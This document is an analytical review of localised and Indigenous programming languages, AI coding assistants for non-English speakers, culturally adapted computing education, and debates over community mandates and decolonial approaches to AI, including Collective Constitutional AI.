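Hermans, who co-wrote the list of 12 aspects, created Hedy, a classroom language that introduces the rules of programming gradually. Children begin with lines such as `print hello`, and later levels add quotation marks and brackets until the children are writing Python. In *Gradual Programming in Hedy* (2021), the first study of its users, participants suggested translating the keywords into children's own languages.

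By 2023 Hedy accepted Arabic digits and commas, both gendered forms of "is" in Arabic, and French keywords with or without accents. Learners can also mix English keywords with those of one other language, so they can move to English gradually. Hedy still uses English word order, a problem its creator helped to identify.

Jon Corbett, a Métis artist and scholar in Canada, developed Cree#, a programming language based on Plains Cree. In *Programming with Cree# and Ancestral Code* (2023), he explains that he began by looking for Cree equivalents of English keywords but soon found that this would not work. When he asked an Elder for the Cree word for "computer", the Elder said there wasn't really one.

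He found an alternative in the work of Kari Noe, a programmer in Hawai'i. Her team had used the Hawaiian word for "river" in place of "if", because a river can branch and later rejoin itself. Corbett did the same in Cree. This is part of one of his examples:

| Cree# | Meaning |
|---|---|
| sîpiy kikway pîhciyihk mînisiwat | Start a river: what does the bag hold? |
| sîpîsis iyinimin | Start a creek for blueberries |
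| asiwahew ayôskan mînisiwat. | Add one raspberry to the bag, then stop |

If the bag contains blueberries, the program follows the first creek. The full stop at the end of that creek also ends the river, so the program leaves the whole "if" statement. A second creek, for a raspberry, ends with *âniskôsîpiy*, "rejoin the river", so the program continues from there.

Corbett also draws on how Cree forms words. Adding a prefix meaning "big" to *atim* (dog) makes *mistatim* (horse), and adding a suffix meaning "small" makes *acimosis* (puppy). In Cree#, the same prefix and suffix increase or decrease a variable's value, although Corbett concedes that the results may not be correct Cree. Every program starts with a version of smudging, the burning of herbs to purify and protect. This step clears the memory and the screen, according to Simon Fraser University (2023), where Corbett teaches.

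In another example, which does not depend on words, Corbett wrote a program that drew portraits of his family in digital beads, row by row, always from left to right. Someone sewing beads would work back and forth with one thread, and in Métis beadwork the unbroken thread has a meaning, so he rewrote the loop to alternate direction with each row. He describes this as choosing culture over efficiency, but the loss of efficiency must be tiny, since a portrait 100 beads wide and 80 high needs 8,000 beads either way. The finished picture is also the same, but the beads appear in a different order, which matters if people watch the portrait being drawn.

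The words in Cree# let Cree speakers think about programming without switching to English, though the language branches, repeats and stores numbers as others do and can't compute anything new. Corbett reports that learners of Cree found his star-shaped keyboard easier to type on than a standard one, but he gives no figures. He told his university that he wants to provide a platform for digital art, so testing how fast people learn to program may not be the right way to judge Cree#.

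### The Scratch study

The best-known evidence that translated keywords help learners comes from Scratch, in which children build programs by snapping together blocks whose labels can be translated. *Coding as another language* (2026) reports that Scratch and ScratchJr, its version for younger children, are available in more than 70 languages.

Sayamindu Dasgupta and Benjamin Mako Hill compared children who used Scratch in English with children in the same country who used it in the local language. According to the abstract of their paper, *Learning to Code in Localized Programming Languages*, they had data on more than 15,000 users over time. The countries were Portugal, Italy, Brazil, Germany and Norway, each of which has one dominant language and a nearly complete translation of Scratch, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Learning to code in one's own language*.

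The study measured each child's block repertoire, the number of different blocks, such as "move" or "say", the child had used so far. Repertoires grew faster among children who used the local language, even after Dasgupta and Hill accounted for how much time the children spent on projects, how many they made and how active they were on the website.

The study cannot establish that the translation caused the faster growth, because it did not randomly assign children to a language. A Brazilian child who chooses English may have an English-speaking parent or have learned from English videos, and such children could differ in other ways that affect learning. The English users also started with larger repertoires, which left them fewer new blocks to discover. The researchers' chart compares typical learners with the same starting repertoire, but this only partly solves the problem. A larger repertoire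 also shows only that a child has used more blocks, not that the child understands them.

Dasgupta and Hill are careful to describe their work as a test of an association. Others have been less careful. Swidan and Hermans, for instance, write that children learned programming concepts faster in their own language.

The study could also underestimate the benefit, because it includes only children who managed to use Scratch and leaves out any who couldn't use it without a translation. All five countries use the Latin alphabet, so the English labels were at least readable. Swidan and Hermans suggest that the difference could be larger for languages with another script. A trial that randomly assigned beginners in Pakistan to English or Urdu blocks would be much more informative.

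### What learners lose by leaving English

A translated programming language is useful only as long as someone maintains it. Bazaz and Beg note that Alif, an Arabic programming language similar to Python, has been difficult to keep up to date with changes to Python. UniversalPython needs much less maintenance because it is only a layer on top of Python, but its users still need English for libraries and their documentation.

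Microsoft once translated WordBasic, a language for automating its word processor, into German and several other languages but later stopped, according to MultiLingual's *Programming and Programmer Languages*. The writer worked at Microsoft at the time and doesn't know why. Excel has kept its translated functions. A German user sees `SUMME` where a British colleague sees `SUM`, but the same file works for both because Excel translates the name when it displays it. Localisation therefore doesn't have to split programmers into separate groups if the software stores the program in a common form.

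Learners who want to work as programmers usually have to move to English eventually. Swidan and Hermans cite a study of students who switched from block-based programming in Spanish to Python, some of whom said they could not understand programs because of the English words. Dodoo, Nelson-Fromm and Guzdial (2025), in *The Teacher's Dilemma*, interviewed eight computing teachers in Texas and Michigan whose classes included pupils still learning English. The teachers wanted tools these pupils could understand, but also wanted to prepare them for the programming languages employers use.

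### Whether AI assistants lower the cost

AI coding assistants could make this choice easier, since a learner can describe a program in Urdu and ask for the code in Python. *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (2024) points out that many students know more about programming than they can express in English. How much an assistant helps them depends partly on how well it handles their language.

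In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI systems more than 1,100 programming problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. They counted an answer as correct only if the code passed every test. For the open models, median accuracy in the best and worst languages differed by 3.6 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the set of problems. For the closed models, the difference ranged from 2.7 to 15.6 points.

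Models tended to do best in the problems' official languages, perhaps because their training data included the originals. English was not always the best language. On problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, translation into English raised the open models' median accuracy by 3.2 points but lowered the closed models' by 5.3.

These gaps look fairly small compared with an earlier result for Code Llama, an older model from Meta. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) cites a 37.8 per cent drop in that model's success when prompted in Chinese instead of English. The tests differed, so the comparison is not a precise measure of progress. Most of the models that Tokumasu and colleagues used, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are well behind those of late 2026. Japanese and Chinese also have far more text online than isiZulu, so the results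 are not a good guide to what an assistant can do in isiZulu.

Correct code can still be unsuitable for the people who use it. Tokumasu and colleagues cite a survey of Spanish-speaking developers, who complained that AI tools had trouble with Spanish words in code and with local naming conventions. Some stopped trusting the suggestions. *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that the quality of the language in a prompt measurably affected the level of the code that models returned.

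An AI assistant may be much less useful for a new programming language than for a new human language. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested four models on 227 difficult tasks in nine programming languages. The models solved between 59 and 89 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt in Python and Java, but only 0 or 1 per cent in Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages with very little code online. Further training on the available code raised this to about 15 per cent, and a method for restoring the models' ability to follow instructions raised it above 25 per cent.

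Gleam and MoonBit are new rather than localised languages, and these models are older, but a language such as Cree# would seem to face the same difficulty because very little code exists for a model to learn from. UniversalPython avoids this problem because an assistant can write ordinary Python, and the transpiler can run in reverse to turn the keywords into Urdu. Translating keywords is less ambitious than Corbett's design, but it lets learners keep using the same tools as other programmers.

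Assistants can also explain code. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (Shen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor built on GPT-4 for a data science course at an American university. When a student asks a question in Mandarin, the tutor translates it into English, searches the course materials and answers in both languages, with a glossary of technical terms. It answered 76 of 91 questions (83.52 per cent) correctly and helpfully.

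No student took part in this evaluation. The questions, mostly in English, came from the course's online forum. The researchers translated them into Mandarin and judged the answers themselves. Students who struggle with English might ask different questions, or ask them less clearly. The tutor also works through English internally, so it makes the course easier to follow without changing its content.

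Learners who use an assistant also give up some control. The company that owns a closed assistant decides how it answers and what it costs, whereas UniversalPython's dictionary is an open file that an Urdu-speaking teacher can correct. Learners who can't read the code an assistant writes also have no good way to check it.

### Teaching programming in two languages

Most research on teaching leaves the programming language in English and changes the language the teacher explains it in. Dodoo and colleagues summarise several such studies. One in India compared students taught in English alone with students taught in English and Tamil. The bilingual group asked more questions, and more complex ones, but the two groups' learning did not differ significantly. A study of Spanish-speaking high school students in the United States found the same pattern.

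In Botswana, a team led by Ethel Tshukudu ran programming sessions for pupils from 16 senior secondary schools, either in English alone or in both Setswana and English. The bilingual group's comfort with programming improved significantly more than the English-only group's. Greater comfort is useful, particularly if it keeps pupils in the course, but it does not show that they can write better programs.

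Some studies did find that students learned better when taught in a local language. Swidan and Hermans describe an Indian study in which university students watched programming videos with English slides. Those who had gone to school in Hindi did better when the spoken explanation was in Hindi. A large study in Hong Kong also suggested that students learned programming better in their first language.

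Other researchers sometimes overstate the evidence. Shen and colleagues write that the bilingual teaching in India improved students' understanding of programming, but Dodoo and colleagues and Swidan and Hermans both report no effect on learning outcomes. A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, so the results do not rule out a modest benefit. They better support the claim that students participate more when they can use their own language.

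### Raspberry Pi's course in Kakuma

Culturally relevant pedagogy adapts the content and methods of teaching to learners' backgrounds. The idea comes largely from the American education scholar Gloria Ladson-Billings, who developed it in the 1990s. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that promotes computing education, used it to prepare a course for refugees in Kakuma, a large camp in Kenya.

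*Embedding culturally relevant pedagogy in practice* (Hall, Grantham and Whyte, 2024) describes a 100-hour, ten-week course for people aged 16 to 25. The foundation adapted some of the material from lessons for English schools. Its staff used a list of ten "areas of opportunity", which cover learners and teachers, the content and its context, methods such as group work and student choice, and school policy.

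They first surveyed the learners and the local facilitators who would run the classes. Many learners wanted to do freelance work and be more independent. The staff then made changes such as these:

- They removed the programming lessons to leave more time for general digital skills, though learners still built websites in HTML.
- They cut nine hours of material for children aged five to eight down to two hours.
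- They added spoken explanations to videos and checked how difficult the English was.
- They had learners look at work on one another's screens, because the classroom had no projector.

Learners found uses that the designers had not planned. Some used their new graphic design skills to make identity cards that showed their status in the camp.

The evidence that the course worked is weak. Afterwards, the foundation's curriculum developers rated how important each of the ten areas had been to their own work. They could not collect data in Kakuma themselves, so they relied on online interviews with facilitators. Hall and colleagues, all three of whom worked for the foundation, report that learners received the course well and that some later became facilitators or found jobs in technology, but they do not say how many and give no test results.

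Many of the changes also had more to do with age, money and electricity than with culture. A poor school in London without a projector would need some of the same changes. Removing programming may well have suited these learners, but it makes the course less relevant to the decolonial aim of changing who builds software.

Other projects make culture part of the programming itself. In Cornrow Curves, for example, learners write code to reproduce braided hairstyles, using repetition and geometry that braiders already know. Geyser (2024), in *Decoloniality, Digital-coloniality and Computer Programming Education*, cites a warning that such lessons can be shallow unless the community takes a real part in designing them. The lessons also take a lot of work to prepare, and students may feel they are not learning what employers want.

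### Imported curricula and ethics courses

Many universities outside rich countries base their courses on guidelines that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society based in New York, publishes with other bodies. Geyser cites a case study of Tumaini University in Tanzania that concluded the standard 2005 information technology curriculum was not enough for local conditions. But the university could hardly ignore the guidelines, because its graduates need qualifications that employers elsewhere recognise.

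The same difficulty is greater in ethics courses. *Making Ethics at Home in Global CS Education*, by Marisol Wong-Villacres and colleagues, draws on 46 educators and practitioners from Latin America, Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and Australian First Nations. As its title suggests, it is about basing ethics teaching on where students live as well as on principles written elsewhere. For the ACM's curriculum, this would mean requiring ethics but letting each country choose its own cases and moral traditions. A course in Nairobi might start with the content moderators who work there, and could use Ubuntu philosophy alongside the ACM's code of ethics.

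Evidence from 46 people can show that a shared curriculum fits badly in some places, but not how widespread the problem is. What teachers say about ethics courses also doesn't measure how their students later behave.

BCS, the professional body that accredits computing degrees in Britain, has audited decolonising activity at universities. Such an audit can establish what departments are doing or plan to do, such as introducing a new reading list, but not whether anyone learns something different as a result.

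### Reading code critically

Geyser, who teaches programming and digital art theory at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg, thinks most of these approaches change the language of the lesson or the setting of the exercise but not the code itself. Students, in her view, still come away believing that code is neutral. She proposes borrowing from critical literacy, a tradition associated with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, in which people learn to ask whose view of the world a text presents as well as what its words mean.

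Many beginners learn the rules of a programming language but get stuck when they have to read code, trace what it does step by step, and write their own. Teachers normally treat these as technical skills. Geyser would have students also ask what the programmer counted as valid, and why, while they practise these skills.

One line from Lark, a common tool for building programming languages, would make a good exercise. Swidan and Hermans use it to show how assumptions about alphabets spread:

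```
LETTER: "a".."z" | "A".."Z"
```

The parsing library Lark has a ready-made definition of a name that counts only a to z, in lower or upper case, as letters. A student reading the definition for its function learns this rule, while one reading critically might ask who can't write a variable name in their own language under it. The rule excludes Urdu, Cree syllabics and the French *é*. Adding more letters would not be enough for Ukrainian, whose word for "name", *ім'я*, contains an apostrophe. A programmer who imports the definition may never notice having made a choice.

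Geyser prefers this approach partly because it could work in large classes and doesn't require a new set of local examples for each group. Students would still learn the skills that employers expect, which might reduce their resistance. However, her article is a proposal based on a review of earlier work and reports no classroom trial. Students might find the questions obvious, or answer them well in class and then import Lark's definition anyway.

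### Whether algorithms have a culture

Many programmers would object that an algorithm is mathematics and has no culture. A correct method for sorting a list works equally well in Lagos and Lisbon. UniversalPython supports this objection, since 108 programs gave the same output after being translated into Urdu and back.

Part of Geyser's reply is too broad. She cites the claim that Western binary logic lies at the core of the digital computer and carries colonial values. The source she quotes links this logic to the philosopher Wittgenstein, but engineers mostly took it from George Boole, a nineteenth-century mathematician. More importantly, the origin of an idea does not determine what it does. Geyser gives no example of a logical operation that would produce a different result if someone else had invented it.

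Her argument is stronger for programs than for pure algorithms. To sort a list of names, a program needs a rule for which of two letters comes first, and that rule varies by language. Swedish puts *ö* after *z*, while German dictionaries treat it much like *o*, so Zorn comes before Öberg in a Swedish directory and after it in a German one. The sorting method is the same, but a programmer who uses only one rule will get the order wrong for one of the two countries.

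Developers of image recognition systems make many more such decisions, including which photographs and categories to use and what error rate is low enough for release. Geyser points out that a long series of small choices about what counts as valid can lead a system to misidentify people's race or gender without anyone intending it. Most of these choices are not in the mathematics, and a programmer who has learned that code is neutral has less reason to look for them.

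## Who speaks for a community and what counts as decolonisation

A programmer who notices a hidden choice, such as which characters the software treats as letters, can let the people it affects make that choice instead. But an entire community can't meet to decide, so somebody has to speak for it. Most of the projects described so far chose who would do this early in their work and wrote little about how they chose.

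### Where a mandate comes from

Projects usually get their authority from a representative body, an open call, paid annotators or a government. Each of these leaves somebody out.

Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, recommend working through a community's representative bodies. They interviewed 17 researchers who worked on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. They say that personal relationships matter too, but that a representative body can deal with outsiders on more equal terms and already has ties within the community. The study itself has limited community representation. Most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, and all three authors did the work at Google.

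An elected council or a group of elders can speak only for the people it recognises. Fernández Sabido and Peniche Sabido (2025), in *Resignificando la tecnología para las lenguas indígenas*, ask whether people stop being Indigenous when they move to a city or no longer speak the language. They suggest that being Indigenous is a matter of degree. A council that requires residence or fluency would exclude many of the people who most need help learning the language. Customary bodies may also give women and young people little say.

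An open call, such as Masakhane's, lets anyone join, but it misses people without spare time or a good internet connection. Those who do join have no duty to report back to other speakers of their language. Paid annotators have an even weaker claim to represent a community, because a company chooses them, tells them how to judge and can reject their work. Recruitment platforms also reach few people in some countries, such as Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

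Governments can supply money and legal authority, as Chile's did for Latam-GPT, but they often neglect peoples who have no state of their own. Fernández Sabido and Peniche Sabido cite other scholars who ask why studios dub films into Danish, with about 5 million speakers, but not into Quechua, with more than 10 million, and who attribute the difference to power. Official status gives a language only limited protection. Guaraní is an official language in Paraguay and Bolivia, and more than 80 per cent of Paraguayans speak it, yet linguists still class it as at risk.

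Governments and communities may also want different things. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, note that national and international bodies promote open data as the way to bring more languages into AI. That conflicts with communities' demands to own and control their data.

### Public input in Collective Constitutional AI

One way to avoid choosing a spokesperson is to ask the public directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about a thousand Americans write a constitution for a chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written principles make it easier for the public to understand and influence how a model behaves.

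A survey company recruited 1,002 adults, chosen to represent the United States by age, gender, income and region. The company could not track race, so it is unknown how many Native Americans or Native Hawaiians took part. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In a March 2023 poll they cite, 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter could have removed a large minority.

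Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes the invitation to participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before they could write one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, leaving 275. One rejected idea was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 each, or roughly one statement in seven.

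Software then grouped participants by how they had voted and found two groups, A and B. Each statement got a score for agreement across both:

score = share of A who agree × share of B who agree

A statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to enter the constitution. The researchers chose this threshold so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. If a statement was equally popular in both groups, about 85 per cent of each had to agree with it. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B, so a statement supported by 95 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B would have the support of about three-quarters of all participants, but it would score 0.38 and fail.

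*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule requires much more than a majority, but it protects only minorities large enough for the software to detect as a group. Suppose ten participants from the same Indigenous people reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If all ten are in group B, which had 386 members, 97.4 per cent of the group still agrees and the statement passes easily.

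The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions: one used Anthropic's and the other used the public's. About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well on general knowledge and maths.

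It was also two to three percentage points worse at reflecting the political opinions of Americans, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants apparently wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views. This is a problem for measures of cultural alignment, because they would give a model a lower score for doing what the public had asked.

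Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well the model followed its constitution, and they say the public in another country might choose different principles. For communities with little experience of AI, they recommend more teaching beforehand, more time for discussion, and a process adapted to local language and customs.

### Participation without power

The participants had no say in whether Anthropic would use their constitution in a product, what the product would be for, or who would profit from it. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution, so the public had some influence, but the company decided how much.

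In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, Mollema (2024) repeats warnings from Birhane and others that industry can co-opt participation and that participation cannot replace democratic decision-making. Mollema also worries that reverse tutelage, the tactic in which the centre learns from the periphery, could become another story of Western generosity where the North "allows" the South to take part.

One way to judge a project is by what its participants could have stopped. The teachers in Hawai'i could tell researchers what ChatGPT got wrong, but they had no power to change it. The three iwi that Keegan wants as guardians of the Waikato-Maniapoto voice would be able to withhold it from everyone. Consultation without a veto can still be useful, since the teachers' complaints were specific enough for a developer to act on. But it is misleading for a company to present people's advice as their consent.

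### Whether a culture has one set of values

Even a body with a strong mandate may describe its people as more united than they are. Critics accuse AI researchers of essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share a fixed nature, when the researchers treat a culture as a country with one set of values. CultureLLM's single "Arabic" answer to each question is one example. Koch and Giunchiglia argue that culture changes, varies within a group and is bound up with power, so it is not a stable variable that researchers can measure in the same way everywhere.

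Calculating a national average is not essentialist in itself. Life expectancy, for example, describes a country without implying that everyone there dies at the same age. The charge of essentialism is much stronger when a developer uses the average as a target and the model then treats every Jordanian as if they were the average Jordanian.

Some researchers respond by dividing countries into smaller groups, but this soon leaves too little data on each one. Five age bands, two sexes, four ethnic groups and five religions make 200 combinations, so a survey of 1,200 people would average six people in each. The same mistake can also recur within each group, as with the Singaporean personas.

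Other researchers want to preserve disagreement within a community. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record disputes over customs, and Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer alignment that preserves differences to alignment that averages them. This works well for a chatbot, which can explain that Igbo families handle a custom in different ways, but it is less useful for a system that has to approve or reject a loan.

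Cultural change is harder to deal with. Koch and Giunchiglia think it may be the most critical difficulty, since tracking a culture means collecting and paying for new data indefinitely. Developers could at least date their sources and test models against the latest surveys, which some models already lag by several years.

Communities sometimes have good reason to present a united culture, because courts and ministries deal more easily with a people whose customs look clear and settled. The literary theorist Gayatri Spivak called this strategic essentialism. It can win rights for the group, but it may also make it harder for members who disagree to be heard.

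### When a government defines the culture

A government that claims to speak for a culture can dismiss its critics as foreign or inauthentic. Varshney, for example, is concerned about Hindu nationalists who borrow decolonial arguments.

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the Communist Party set out in 2012. Xi Jinping said in 2014 that these values must be rooted in traditional Chinese culture. The rules also ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, journalists found that its chatbot would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Because the model's weights were open, the American company Perplexity soon retrained it to answer such questions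 and released that version, but people in China who rely on approved services don't have that option.

Te Hiku and the Chinese government both claim that a people may set the terms on which AI handles its culture, but they restrict very different things. Te Hiku controls the recordings in its care, but it cannot stop a Māori speaker from criticising the station or building a rival tool. China's rules limit what a whole population can learn, including about its own past. A claim to cultural authority seems more credible when members of the community can dispute it openly and go elsewhere. Not every Indigenous organisation would meet that condition, and some governments would.

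### Tuck and Yang's case for a literal meaning

Two well-known arguments say that many people who use the word "decolonise" should not. Tuck and Yang (2012), in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, were writing about American education, but their argument also applies to much of the work on AI. It runs roughly as follows:

- Some colonisers take goods and people away to enrich another country. Settlers, as in the United States, come to stay, so what they most need is land.
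- Settler colonialism therefore continues for as long as settlers hold the land.
- To undo it, they must return the land, "all of the land, and not just symbolically".
- When people use "decolonisation" for other good causes, settlers can feel innocent without giving anything up.

Tuck and Yang call these ways of relieving guilt "settler moves to innocence" and describe six of them. At least three have close parallels in AI. The first is equivocation, or calling every form of oppression colonial, which hides that some oppressed people also live on taken land. The second is treating critical awareness as decolonisation. Tuck and Yang criticise Freire, whose ideas inspired Geyser's proposal for reading code, for placing liberation mainly in people's minds. The third is research that reduces Indigenous people to an asterisk marking a sample too small to report. Surveys that do not record race,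 such as the one for Collective Constitutional AI, don't identify Indigenous participants at all.

The argument fits Hawai'i, New Zealand and Australia well. Even if ChatGPT gave a perfect account of Queen Lili'uokalani's side of the story, nobody would get any land back. Tuck and Yang would probably call this harm reduction, their term for work that is valuable but only a stopgap. Their argument also complicates Latam-GPT's claim to defend a Latin American identity against foreign technology. To the Mapuche, whose lands Chile conquered in the nineteenth century, the Chilean state is itself a coloniser.

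Tuck and Yang's view of decolonisation as the return of land fits Nigeria or India less well, because most of the colonisers there left. The best reply to them uses their own statement that decolonisation takes a different shape in each context. Where colonisers mainly extracted wealth, they say, it could involve formerly colonised people seizing that wealth. Giving those people a share in the ownership and profits of AI would be much closer to this than giving them a model that is better at Yoruba. Tuck and Yang still have doubts about seizing wealth, because the new owners may go on exploiting land and other people in the same way.

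Their argument gives engineers little to do, because a software team can't return a country to its people. But a company could refuse to build a data centre on Indigenous land without the people's consent. Projects with more modest aims could describe those aims plainly, for example as "Māori-controlled speech software".

### Táíwò's case for African agency

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian-born philosopher at Cornell University, objects for a different reason in his 2022 book *Against Decolonisation*. He does not defend empire, and *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name* (Hull, 2023) quotes him as calling the prevailing view of colonialism "necessarily and justifiably negative".

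Nyamnjoh (2024) explains in *Against Decolonization* that Táíwò separates two meanings of "decolonisation". The first is self-government in politics and economics, which he supports. The second extends decolonisation to culture and ideas. In *Against Decolonization*, Táíwò says this second kind requires formerly colonised people to give up anything with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past".

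Táíwò's objection seems to assume that ideas do not belong for ever to the people who first had them or the empire that spread them, and that Africans who adopted foreign ideas made real choices and often changed what they adopted. He told Times Higher Education (*Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*) that Christian missions, led by Africans who had returned from abroad, began West Africa's transition to modernity, and that colonialism then "subverted" it. If he is right, people who call modern ideas colonial credit the colonisers with something Africans did.

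Few developers hold the view that Táíwò criticises. Lelapa AI used neural networks invented elsewhere, and Te Hiku used Nvidia's software. His criticism applies better to the claim that binary logic carries colonial values into every computer. It also applies to the assumption that a Nigerian with individualist opinions must have a colonised mind.

African agency can also be a reason to criticise AI. When GPT-4 "corrected" Nigerian English, it undid choices Nigerians had made about a language they had adopted. Táíwò's argument is also compatible with the complaint about control, because his first meaning of decolonisation includes economic self-government. An African government that depends on foreign companies for its public services has less of the independence he values.

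The best reply to Táíwò is that people need real alternatives to exercise agency. In another review of his book, *Against Decolonisation*, the reviewer calls it scarcely debatable that structures of domination outlasted colonial rule, but asks whether criticising them leads to action. Zhang and colleagues show that alternatives are scarce in language models, and users cannot choose a traditional reply if models hardly ever offer one. Anyone who makes this argument should also accept the result if many Nigerians, given a real choice, prefer the individualist reply.

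### Disenclosure, positionality and plurification

Some recent proposals try to define more precisely what decolonial AI should do. Each would set different requirements for, say, a Swahili health chatbot that runs on an American company's model.

Mollema takes the word "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe. It means taking down the barriers that colonial rule put up around land, bodies and minds. For AI, Mollema distinguishes political barriers, ecological barriers and epistemic barriers, which concern whose knowledge counts. The chatbot's makers would have to consider who owns the model, what its data centres and mines do to the environment, and whether it recognises East African medical knowledge. Making the chatbot fluent would be far from enough, and Mollema warns that companies can use small reforms as cover.

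The proposal is very broad. Mollema's "wretched of AI" include Dutch families whose children the state took away after false accusations of benefit fraud. This was a grave injustice, but calling it colonial comes close to what Tuck and Yang mean by equivocation. Mollema also wrongly blames the welfare-fraud system SyRI for the scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority used its own risk model.

A deeper problem with disenclosure is that some barriers protect people. Te Hiku's licence restricts who can use Māori data, and removing it would mostly help large companies. Mollema could answer that only oppressive barriers have to go, but developers would then need a way to tell which barriers are oppressive, and disenclosure does not provide one.

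Positionality is a less demanding approach. Murray-Rust and colleagues want people to state the perspective a model reflects, so that others can challenge it. They distinguish the position of a model's makers, the position those makers intend it to have, and the position it shows in use. The chatbot's makers might state that American engineers chose the base model, that the chatbot was meant to follow Kenyan medical guidance, and that in tests it still answered as if patients could afford a private doctor.

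Murray-Rust and colleagues point out that current disclosures tend to describe people in weak positions, such as annotators, while the companies make general statements about their own values. They acknowledge that applying positionality to corporate products may seem wrong, because feminist scholars developed the concept to explain why people doubt marginalised speakers. They reply that people believe models too readily, which is the opposite problem. Disclosure would help users challenge the chatbot, but it would not oblige the company to change anything.

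Koch and Giunchiglia use "plurification" to mean making room for several ways of knowing throughout a system. They look for this in the system's technology, its data, the surrounding norms and laws, its economics, and the situations in which people use it. The Swahili chatbot might do well on data but badly on economics if local translators did the work and got no share of the income. Koch and Giunchiglia conclude that most existing research changes only what models represent or output and leaves questions of power unresolved.

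One of their examples is the Universal Knowledge Core, which stores concepts separately from words so that translation doesn't have to go through English. Swahili has different words for rice in the field (*mpunga*), uncooked rice (*mchele*) and cooked rice (*wali*). A system with a concept for each could keep distinctions that might be lost in one built around the English word. Somebody still has to decide which concepts to include, so the central list may have a bias of its own. Giunchiglia also helped create the Universal Knowledge Core, so the paper's praise for it is not independent.

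Of the three proposals, positionality is the easiest to put into practice and the least likely to transfer control. Plurification gives the most useful checklist. Disenclosure requires the most of owners but includes the least guidance on how to do it.

### Refusing the technology

Under all three proposals, a community might still not want the system at all. Mollema quotes the South African scholar Rachel Adams, who says people should be able "to conceive of a future without AI". Refusal can also be narrower. A community might keep funeral songs out of a speech recogniser but welcome its use for the news, or accept a local developer but turn down a foreign one.

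There are practical as well as moral reasons to refuse. Fernández Sabido and Peniche Sabido reviewed earlier efforts to revive Indigenous languages and concluded that technology from outside often had the opposite of its intended effect, while technology made within communities could be a powerful means of expression. The people Cooper and colleagues interviewed advised researchers to start from a need the community has expressed, not from a tool. That need might be for more teachers or a better archive instead of a model.

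Refusal works best before anyone has collected the data. It can also leave people without health advice, because those who reject a health chatbot may have no nurse to ask instead. If a village refuses a pregnancy chatbot, women who wanted to use it lose it too, so refusing on the village's behalf requires a mandate as much as agreeing does.
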